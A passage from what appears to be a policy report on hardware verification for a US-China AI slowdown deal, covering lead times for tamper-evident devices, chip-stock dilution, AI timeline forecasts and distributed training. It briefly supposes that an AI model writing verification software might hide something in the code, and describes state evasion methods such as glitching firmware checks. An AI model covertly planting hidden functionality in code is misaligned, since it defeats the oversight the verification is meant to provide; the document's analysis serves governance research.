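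Milton acknowledges that he is "talking our own book". His first recommendation is that AISI work with existing projects, such as Amodo's own pilot in Sheffield. AISI would not have to pay Amodo, but a government review would still help the company. An open competition for the later grants would reduce the conflict of interest.

Britain's main advantage is that AISI already exists, has money and works with the leading AI companies. Its main weakness is political, because China may see a device from a close American ally as little better than an American one. Britain would therefore need to involve Chinese engineers early. In September, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed Australia as a provider of verification, but Australia would have the same problem. Britain also can't secure American companies' cooperation, which IFP's consortium is meant to do. The two plans are compatible,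 and IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification.

Neither the British nor the American government seems to have responded publicly to these proposals by early December 2026. CAISI, which IFP wants to co-lead the consortium, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The partnership with Scale produced a test of how AI models handle potentially dangerous chemistry questions, which has little to do with checking what a rival's data centre computes.

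In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says President Trump strongly opposes pacing AI. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but not by enough to override his veto without Republican votes. Wiblin thinks Congress could still act through bills it has to pass anyway, and a modest budget for verification research would fit into one more easily than new rules for AI companies. The NSF could start without Congress, but it would need an administration willing to fund tools best known for a purpose the president rejects.

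## How long the tools take to develop and install

The lead time of a verification tool runs from the start of serious work until the tool covers enough chips to matter. In that time, engineers must design it, opponents must attack it, factories must make it, technicians must install it and both governments must accept it. More money would speed up only some of these steps.

### What money can speed up

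Money helps most with research. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, divide the development of FlexHEG, the secure processor and enclosure for AI chips, into four projects: an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, the processor itself, a way to record what the chips compute, and software that checks the records against the rules. The estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The 15 full-time engineers in Milton's count would need three and a half to six years if they did nothing else. In theory, 60 engineers could finish in 10 to 18 months.

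In practice the projects would take longer, because each depends partly on the one before, but much of the work can overlap. For example, the people writing the checking software could practise on records from ordinary AI programming tools before the recording system exists. Petrie and Aarne have in mind a budget of $10–100 million.

Adversarial testing is harder to speed up. Testers can't attack a complete device until there is a prototype, and if they find a serious flaw, the engineers have to revise the design. But a bigger budget can pay for several teams to attack at once, and some of the testing can start earlier. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of chips already on sale.

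Manufacturing time depends on whether the tool is part of the chip. A factory can make more network taps or power sensors if someone pays for them. A built-in feature has to wait for a new chip design, and Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change takes Nvidia about three years from design to rollout. Public money probably wouldn't shorten this much, because Nvidia already has strong commercial reasons to hurry. A government might still get the feature into the next design instead of the one after. CNAS suggests promising chipmakers better access to export markets if they add the security features, an incentive that would require no public spending.

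The main burdens of installation are labour and disruption. If a team of technicians could fit devices to four eight-chip servers a day, 50 teams would cover a data centre with 100,000 chips in about two months. The owner would lose some computing time and might want to wait for scheduled maintenance. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it, and perhaps 20% with high-level political backing.

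Getting both sides to accept the tools is the hardest stage to speed up with money. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted data centre might take years of collaboration, because any company in the supply chain could have hidden a weakness in the hardware. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways to protect chips against sabotage during design and manufacture. They found that no single technique was enough, so a suspicious government would have to combine several.

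Acceptance could overlap with the other stages if engineers from both countries examined the designs from the beginning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that design takes 18 months, testing and manufacture take a year each, installation takes six months, and acceptance takes two years. These stages take six years one after another, but the total could fall to four if acceptance overlapped with the rest. Doubling the research budget would save only nine months, even if it halved the design time. In this example, involving Chinese engineers early could save more time than a larger grant.

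### The published estimates

Published estimates of lead time differ partly because they stop at different stages. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of work to protect their chips adequately against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites the same CNAS report for the estimate that enough of the new chips would be in use only after another four years. Together, the two stages would take five and a half to eight years.

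*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on a forecasting blog, starts from the CNAS report's estimate that fully tamper-proof chips would take four to eight years to develop. It subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, though its author says this adjustment is uncertain, and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centres.

| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Time | Basis |
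|---|---|---:|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Adequate protection against tampering | 18 months–4 years | Work by leading chip firms |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Secure processor added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Literature and talks with experts |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | More secure new chips, including replacement of the stock | 2–5 years | Same |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Inference-only chips, before mass production | At least 2 years | Same |
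| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG through added devices or new firmware | 2–4 years | Assumes easy integration |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG built into new chips, including displacement of old ones | 3.7–7.9 years | Rough design time plus data on chip stocks |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Checking rules on data-centre computing | "A few years" | Assumes serious effort |
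| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, from early 2026 | Added devices that reveal tampering | 3–8 years | Adjusts earlier estimates |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, from early 2026 | Tamper-proof chips in major data centres | 6–12 years | Same, plus replacement |
| IFP, August 2026 | Mature FlexHEG prototype | 3 years | Proposed programme, before commercial development |

These estimates are judgements about work that nobody has finished, and they are less independent than the table suggests. Onni Aarne is an author of the CNAS report, the FlexHEG estimates and the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report. The estimates assume a serious effort, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of the Oxford report calls "intense".

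Based on Petrie and Aarne's figures, if such an effort began in January 2027, added devices would come into use between early 2029 and early 2031, and chips with built-in FlexHEG would replace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Based on Scher and Thiergart's more optimistic figures, added processors would be ready between 2028 and 2030.

### What happened to the 2024 estimates

If serious work had begun when Scher and Thiergart wrote, a secure processor for existing chips would have been ready between late 2025 and late 2027. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of one ready for large-scale use. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres planned for the rest of the decade. The 2027 target now looks unachievable, since IFP's plan allows three years just to reach a mature prototype.

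Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature, including methods for securely counting a chip's operations and proving how a developer trained a model. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for debugging and aren't designed to resist tampering. Ansari relied on published work, so he could have missed secret government projects. The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues proposed is also at an early stage.

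Another prediction has held up better. Scher and Thiergart thought it would take less than two years to develop a way to check chips' activity against recordings of approved work. Kimpson's current monitor, which does something similar, worked on a single chip in 2026. The research came roughly on time, but nobody has mass-produced the sensors or shown that the method would catch a state determined to cheat.

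CNAS expected that firmware updates could quickly deliver simple controls to exported chips. Nvidia's location software arrived seven months after members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act. The software is weaker than the operating licences CNAS had in mind, but it shows how quickly a chipmaker can act when it has a commercial or political reason. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic, as FlashProve showed for zero-knowledge proofs.

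A lack of funding probably explains most of the delay in building devices. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute in November 2024, and engineers demonstrated an early prototype that month. No FlexHEG projects were active by the time the essay was written, which it attributes to the cost of the work and the lack of customers. The $4 million was less than half the lowest budget Petrie and Aarne suggested. CNAS had assumed an effort by chip firms, but those firms did not lead the work on tamper-proofing.

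The 2024 estimates therefore haven't had a fair test. They could still be too optimistic, because some of the problems are hard. Petrie and Aarne note that people have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in nuclear verification, and a seal only has to show that someone opened a container. An enclosure that protects an AI chip from a hostile state has to do much more while letting heat out and data through. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible but expects early versions to compromise on security. With more funding, developers would probably turn taps and sensors into usable products fairly soon. For tamper-proof enclosures, they might first have to find out whether the strongest versions are possible.

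### How quickly new chips dilute the old ones

Suppose that every new AI chip is verifiable and that no old chip retires. If the world's total computing power grows G-fold each year, the share that remains unverifiable after t years is

1/Gᵗ

Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. The estimate dates from early 2025 and leaves out other companies' chips, so the table also includes slower and faster growth rates.

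| Years after all new chips become verifiable | G = 2 | G = 2.3 | G = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 11% |
| 3 | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% | 1% |

Using Epoch AI's data, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an old generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one arrives. If total computing power grows by a factor of 2.3 each year (G = 2.3), old chips would supply 11% of it after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years.

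However, the unverifiable share falls only because the total number of chips grows. If every new chip had been verifiable from the moment the world had 20.2 million frontier chips, those chips would still be unverifiable two years later, and they would be enough for many training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The falling share is reassuring if a treaty only has to stop a cheat from overtaking the best declared models, but much less so if the treaty sets a fixed limit on training, as MIRI's draft does. A cheat could use the old chips to exceed that limit as easily as before. Scrapping them would help if inspectors could confirm it.

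Production of verifiable chips also can't begin immediately. If it begins in three years and computing power keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, the stock of unverifiable computing power will first grow about 12-fold. Its share of the total will then take 2.8 years to fall to 10%. Starting later doesn't lengthen those 2.8 years, but each year of delay multiplies the computing power that someone has to monitor or replace by 2.3.

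Some manufacturers might also refuse to take part. If only 80% of new computing power were verifiable, the unverifiable share would be 35% after two years and would never fall below 20%. This could easily happen if American chipmakers adopted a verification feature and Chinese ones didn't.

A treaty could slow the replacement of old chips. If it restricted chip production so that total computing power grew only 1.3-fold a year, old chips would still supply 59% of the total after two years. States that want to limit the number of chips therefore can't rely on new production to shrink the old chips' share, and would have to replace those chips deliberately or add devices to them.

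### Adding devices or waiting for new chips

New firmware is the quickest change because it needs no new hardware. But the chip's manufacturer usually has to sign it, and the firmware is only as secure as the chip it runs on. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb a chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature, so that it accepts unauthorised firmware. A state could probably learn to do this on chip models that lack protection.

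An added device can have its own security. Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network card, which connects a group of AI chips to the rest of the data centre, so it can inspect the data passing between the two. Other companies could develop such a card, but they would need substantial help from chip designers or data-centre operators to install it. Replacing a less important component, such as the controller that monitors a server's condition, would require less cooperation but might provide weaker evidence.

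Built-in hardware should be more secure, because an attacker would find it harder to separate from the chip. Its great disadvantage is that it does nothing for chips already in use. It may also not reach Chinese data centres that can't buy the newest American chips, whereas engineers could fit add-on devices to the chips those data centres already have. For a deal between the United States and China, this seems a decisive reason not to wait for built-in hardware.

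Another way to save time is to accept a lower standard of security. Ansari argues that a treaty needs hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lowers its estimate from 6–12 years to 3–8 when this standard is combined with adding devices instead of replacing chips. Inspectors would have to visit occasionally to look for signs of tampering, so a state that refuses visits would have to wait for more secure hardware.

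Governments could add devices now and build better features into later chips. Petrie and Aarne expect engineers could reuse much of the design and code from a network card in other parts of a chip. CNAS points out that governments don't have to use the features as soon as manufacturers install them, so the hardware could spread before a treaty. After the H20 dispute, though, China would probably want to examine even a dormant feature before allowing it into its data centres.

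The plan depends on how easily the devices fit modern AI hardware, which Petrie and Aarne call their main uncertainty. If integration is difficult, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to build the features into their chips, and the estimate of two to four years would no longer apply. They suggest finding out how often AI servers need maintenance, how far operators could reduce it, and exactly when chips carry out instructions and change their memory. This research would be cheap compared with building the whole system, and it could begin in existing data centres without a treaty or a new chip.

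## Whether the tools will be ready before transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Forecasters rarely try to date anything so broad, and instead predict narrower milestones, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers or researchers. By November 2026, some well-known forecasters thought AI would probably be able to replace the researchers in 2027. By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, if engineers began serious work in January 2027, the first added devices would be in use in early 2029 at best.

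### The case that the tools will come too late

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* counts its lead times from early 2026. If money were plentiful and chipmakers cooperated, the major data centres could have tamper-proof chips between 2032 and 2037. Added devices that reveal tampering, combined with occasional inspections, could be in place between 2029 and 2033. The essay says a full effort will probably begin only after governments have drafted rules, which would delay both ranges by about a year. It treats even these later dates as possible rather than likely. The author's calculations assume a 60% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, arrives by 2030.

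Manufacturing schedules support this pessimism. Changing an AI chip's silicon takes more than two years, so engineers who started in January 2027 would probably miss Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, due in 2028. The first models trained on a new chip come later still, about a year after release in Blackwell's case. Verification built into the silicon is therefore unlikely to cover any frontier training before about 2030, and even then most chips in use would be older ones.

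Other changes are much faster. New firmware takes a month or two, and a manufacturer can introduce it at almost any point in production. Adding a small processor to the circuit board around the chip might take a few months. That processor could fingerprint every set of weights loaded onto the chip. A chip serving customers loads a limited number of models, while a chip in a training run receives new weights all the time, so a very large number of distinct fingerprints would suggest training. The method is imperfect. Engineers could perhaps add the processor to Feynman boards, and new firmware could still reach most Rubin chips.

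*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* recommends the same order, starting with software updates, then hardware that reveals tampering, and finally hardware that withstands it. The paper ends on a "cautiously optimistic" note. The pessimism about timing is well founded for the most secure hardware but less so for simpler tools, unless AI progress is so fast that even those would be late.

### What the newest forecasts measure

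The most alarming forecasts rely heavily on a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests, and that this was mostly because AI was helping with the research.

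Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence to protect its trade secrets. Public data also show less of a change, and IFP noted in August that independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. One possible reason is that companies use their best models internally before releasing them. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The data from Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

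Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress among them, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group wrote the update quickly and say it may contain modelling errors, but they doubt these would change the conclusion.

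Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028.

The same group's earlier forecasts concerned a less demanding milestone. An "automated coder", in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of their methods starts with u, the factor by which AI already speeds up coding, and assumes that u − 1 doubles every d months. If an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, it will arrive in

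d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)] months

Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August were u = 2, d = 5 months and U = 20, which put the date about 21 months away, in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest that d is closer to 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Which estimate of d is better depends largely on how well the employees can judge their own productivity. Kokotajlo and his co-authors suspect that the employees overestimate it.

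Other forecasters use different milestones. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, has questions on a "weakly general" AI and on a stricter version that must also be able to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

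| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by end of 2028 |
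| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including physical skills | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals at non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

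The dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. A company could automate its own research long before AI outperformed most lawyers, accountants and managers, so the panel's date of 2050 doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's date of 2028. The panel may also be too cautious, since the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company raising money has reasons to set ambitious goals.

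These forecasts can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Halstead gave the automated coder only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, and three months later he and his colleagues expected the more demanding milestone in 2027. That is a very large change to base on a report whose main evidence is secret. Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* says that a mid-January prediction about software tasks already looked clearly too conservative by early March. But progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, the widely read scenario that Kokotajlo led. In August AI Futures Project estimated that it had gone at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

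Since August, AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The forecasts are therefore estimates of when the milestones could arrive if nobody intervenes, and they would not hold if a deal succeeded.

### How the starting date changes the odds

A simple calculation shows what these dates mean for verification. Suppose that the lead time for a usable set of tools is equally likely to be anything from one to five years. This is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, although it overlaps with most of the published estimates for added devices. If work begins at time s, the chance that the tools are ready by time t, with both measured in years, is

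(t − s − 1)/4

The result can't go below 0 or above 1.

| Work begins | Ready by end of 2027 | By mid-2028 | By mid-2030 | By start of 2032 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2027 | 0% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| January 2028 | 0% | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| January 2029 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |

If governments need the tools by the end of 2027, none of these starting dates is early enough. If they need them by mid-2028, only an immediate start gives them even a poor chance. For the later deadlines, each year of delay lowers the chance of having the tools in time by 25 percentage points.

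Governments don't know which deadline they face. If they thought the deadline was equally likely to be mid-2028, mid-2030 or the start of 2032, starting in January 2027 would give them a 58% chance of being ready in time. Starting a year later would give them 37.5%. Waiting a year to see whose forecast is right would lower that chance by about 21 percentage points.

The 100% in the table follows from the assumption that the tools take at most five years, so it shouldn't reassure anyone. Some tools may take much longer, and tamper-proof enclosures that can withstand a hostile state may never work. The calculation also treats the tools as if they all become ready at once, when some would be useful years before the rest.

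### When rivals would want a deal

The tools have to be ready when governments want a deal, which may be before or after AI can automate AI research. If AI becomes transformative in 2028, tools finished in 2030 would be worthless only if no deal after 2028 could do any good. That might be true. If automated research improved AI tenfold within months, inspectors might arrive to find that the dangerous system already existed. But IFP thinks full automation might also only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, for example because data is scarce. In that case, governments could still have plenty to limit in 2030.

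A deal might also follow an accident. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and have interviewed arms control negotiators, tell Shapira that a formal treaty is unrealistic because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect instead that AI will eventually cause a disaster with a large death toll, and that Trump will then negotiate directly with Xi. Jeremie Harris says the technology to confidently confirm China's compliance does not exist today.

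If the Harris brothers are right, forecasts of automated research are a poor guide to when the tools will be needed, because a disaster could happen next month or in 2031. Slowing down already has some public support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A frightening accident would probably increase voters' interest in a deal, though the poll doesn't show that they would accept its drawbacks.

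Very fast AI progress could both leave engineers less time to build verification tools and make governments less likely to agree to a treaty. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates an 18% chance of a treaty on AI by 2030, combining a 10% chance if AGI arrives by then with a 30% chance if it does not. It gives the lower figure on the grounds that AGI would raise international tension and disrupt negotiations.

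The same author gives a 15% chance that the United States and China sign a treaty involving hardware verification by 2030, and about 30% if devices that reveal tampering are available by 2029. Governments that had paid for such devices by then would probably be more interested in a treaty to begin with, so the higher estimate doesn't mean that the devices themselves would double the chance. The author warns that all of these probabilities rest largely on intuition.

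Cruder tools could be enough for the first deal. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly fit to existing data centres. It uses network taps and recomputation. The prover and the verifier each supply their own trusted computers and then compare the results, so they would not have to agree on a single trusted cluster. Both sides would still have to accept the taps and the arrangements for protecting confidential data, and the system is so far only a design. Shih and colleagues conclude that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

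If governments want a deal before any of these tools work, they will have to fall back on the inspectors, chip records and halts that Scher and Thiergart, Barnett and others describe. IFP expects that intelligence agencies would then play a large part in certifying that the other side was complying.

Mowshowitz argues that a plan in this area is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if it doesn't. For verification, this suggests training inspectors and writing firmware immediately while continuing to develop taps and secure hardware. A government that worked only on tamper-proof chips would not have them ready by 2027, and one that relied entirely on emergency inspections would have nothing better to fall back on if there turned out to be more time.

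### Buying time with a slowdown

A first, crude deal could give engineers time to build better tools for a second one. Joshua Clymer looked into this for about a week in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*. He thinks strict measures, such as wiping chips' memory every few minutes or rerunning declared work very accurately, could probably hold back training for at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. The measures might take a year to put in place, so one year into the agreement engineers would have had two years to work on verification, and might be able to add more robust security features to the chips themselves. Clymer first called it an open question whether anyone could develop the strict measures at short notice, but later decided it was feasible.

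If work on better tools begins in January 2027, the readiness calculation gives only a 12.5% chance that they are ready by mid-2028. If a crude deal starts then and delays the dangerous milestone by one year, that chance rises to 37.5%. A two-year delay raises it to 62.5%.

Some proposals aim for a much longer delay. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The project wants a "verified slowdown" that spreads development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The hardwired pause on making training-capable chips could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient, its proponents write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier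 AI isn't impossible*. Ten years would cover most of the published lead times, including much of the 6–12 year range for tamper-proof chips.

*AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

A slowdown would give engineers more time to build verification tools only if each side believed that the other had slowed down, which is hardest to confirm at the beginning, when the tools are worst. The first stage would probably have to be either a crude restriction that is simple to check, such as a halt, or one with inspections intrusive enough to need little technology. Both governments would have to accept that burden for a year or two on the promise of something better. If the engineers fell behind schedule, one side might withdraw.

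Timing is an even greater difficulty. Clymer warns that "all bets are off" if an agreement starts during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. His measures work by restricting communication between servers, and a powerful AI might invent training methods that need much less of it. A slowdown would therefore give governments the most time if they began it early, before the evidence of danger was clearest. If they wait for the sort of disaster that the Harris brothers expect, they might have the will to act, but a slowdown would gain them much less time.

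### Whether AI could speed up the engineering

AI could also speed up the work. Redwood Research finds that AI systems can now often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to check. It expected that by the end of 2026 they would succeed half the time at such tasks that would take people years or even decades, if the tasks did not need many new ideas.

Parts of verification fit this description well. A program can check whether a network tap keeps up with the traffic on a cable, whether a model gives identical results each time, or whether a cryptographic proof has become faster to produce. AI may also help with more open-ended research. IFP cites a project on an unsolved problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. However, this comparison covers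 only one problem and two people.

Security is harder to check. A test can show that an enclosure withstood certain attacks, but not that a state's engineers will never find one that succeeds. AI could try many more attacks on a prototype than a small human team could, but engineers would still have to build the prototype. Trust may also take longer to establish if AI designs the device. Chinese experts would want to examine a device whose software was written by an American model, and might reasonably wonder whether the model had hidden something in the code.

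The larger problem is that AI may speed up its own development more than it speeds up verification. Suppose a monitoring device and a dangerous AI milestone are both three years away. The device needs 18 months of research, followed by 18 months of manufacturing, installation and negotiation, while the milestone needs only research. If AI doubles the speed of research in both fields, the device takes 27 months and the milestone takes 18, so the device is nine months late. If research becomes ten times faster, the device still takes almost 20 months, but the milestone takes less than four.

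This exaggerates the gap, because AI development also has to wait for new chips and long training runs. A verification tool made only of firmware or software would also gain much more from AI than one that needs a factory. But a government that relied on AI to speed up a late hardware programme would be taking a risk, because the same AI progress is what makes the programme late. It could reduce the risk by ordering parts, preparing data centres and settling inspection rules in advance, so that less slow work remained when AI finished the design.

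Governments could also influence which research AI speeds up. IFP's version of pacing would free computing power. If companies spent some of it on verification, AI could help finish the verification tools while the deal held back the research those tools are meant to check.

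## Whether tools built now will fit future AI development

Faster engineering helps only if the finished tools still suit the way companies develop AI. Most current designs assume that a dangerous capability needs many chips, that those chips sit in a few large data centres, that a verifier can tell training from inference, and that the computation runs on specialised chips. Specialised chips still do nearly all frontier computation, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 has weakened the other three assumptions.

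### How quickly fewer chips become enough

Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so a given capability needs less compute each year. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100,000 chips today and the compute it needs falls by a factor of r each year. If the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same, then after t years the capability needs

100,000/rᵗ chips

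Estimates of r vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists several, starting with a 3-fold fall per year, which Ho and others calculated from language models released between 2012 and 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) later estimated a 6-fold fall per year by combining scores from many tests. When they compared individual models instead, they got results from 2-fold to 400-fold, and they call that method quite unreliable.

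MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure, 60-fold a year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly developers could match a capability others had already reached. Its estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how the data are averaged, and it forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Stated uncertainty | Chips after 1 year | Chips after 2 years |
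|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | Ho and others, 2024 | 1.5- to 64-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2- to 50-fold | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2- to 50-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest result | 2- to 200-fold, around a forecast of 20-fold | 1,700 | 28 |

A site with 11,000 chips uses about 11 megawatts, which is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. A site with 2,800 chips would look like many ordinary buildings, and 28 chips would fit in a few server cabinets. More efficient chips make hiding easier. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If the compute needed also fell 3-fold a year, a 100-megawatt project would need only about 4 megawatts after two years, provided the cheat could get the newest chips.

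Several kinds of evidence support the lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three separate estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Companies also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

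A verifier should still take the higher rates seriously, because someone cheating may only want to copy something that already exists. Copying takes less computing than inventing, partly because a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the computing. It would be rash to rule out 10-fold, though planning on 60-fold every year would be rash too.

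### Why the best systems may still need the most compute

Better methods help the owners of large data centres too. If methods improve 3-fold each year, then after two years a site with 100,000 chips could do what would now take 900,000. A hidden site with 11,000 chips could train models as good as today's best, but they would still be far behind the new ones.

Large sites may even benefit more than small ones from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains in language models between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations, both of which save more at larger scales. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, it needed 6 times less compute than an older design in small training runs, but 26 times less in runs about 30 times larger. If most progress works like this,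 a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the gains in efficiency, and a small hidden cluster would benefit less from each new idea.

That would be very good news for verification, but the experiments were tiny. Epoch AI points out that the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real training runs, and that they ran no experiments on improvements in data.

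If the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building a model that can design a biological weapon, a hidden site is still dangerous no matter how far its models lag behind the declared ones. Barnett therefore thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well as computing.

Fixed limits on computing also become outdated quickly because data centres grow. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. By December 2025, one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

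### Training spread over distant sites

The largest companies already train models in several buildings at once. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, but used more than 100,000 chips across several for Llama 4. They expect future projects to connect regions more than 200 km apart, because no single place can supply enough electricity. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters (Lockwood, *Multicluster training*). Microsoft says it has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart, to work as a single system (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory?*).

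These sites are enormous and easy to find, so they are hard to verify only if the verifier treats each one separately. A company could divide a forbidden training run between two data centres and report a permitted run at each. Ansari compares this to splitting a bank deposit so that each part stays below the amount a bank has to report. The verifier has to add up the computing done across sites and check the data sent between them.

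Small, scattered sites are a bigger problem. Most internet connections are far too slow for the corrections that chips normally exchange at every training step, but the DiLoCo method lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) continues this work at Google.

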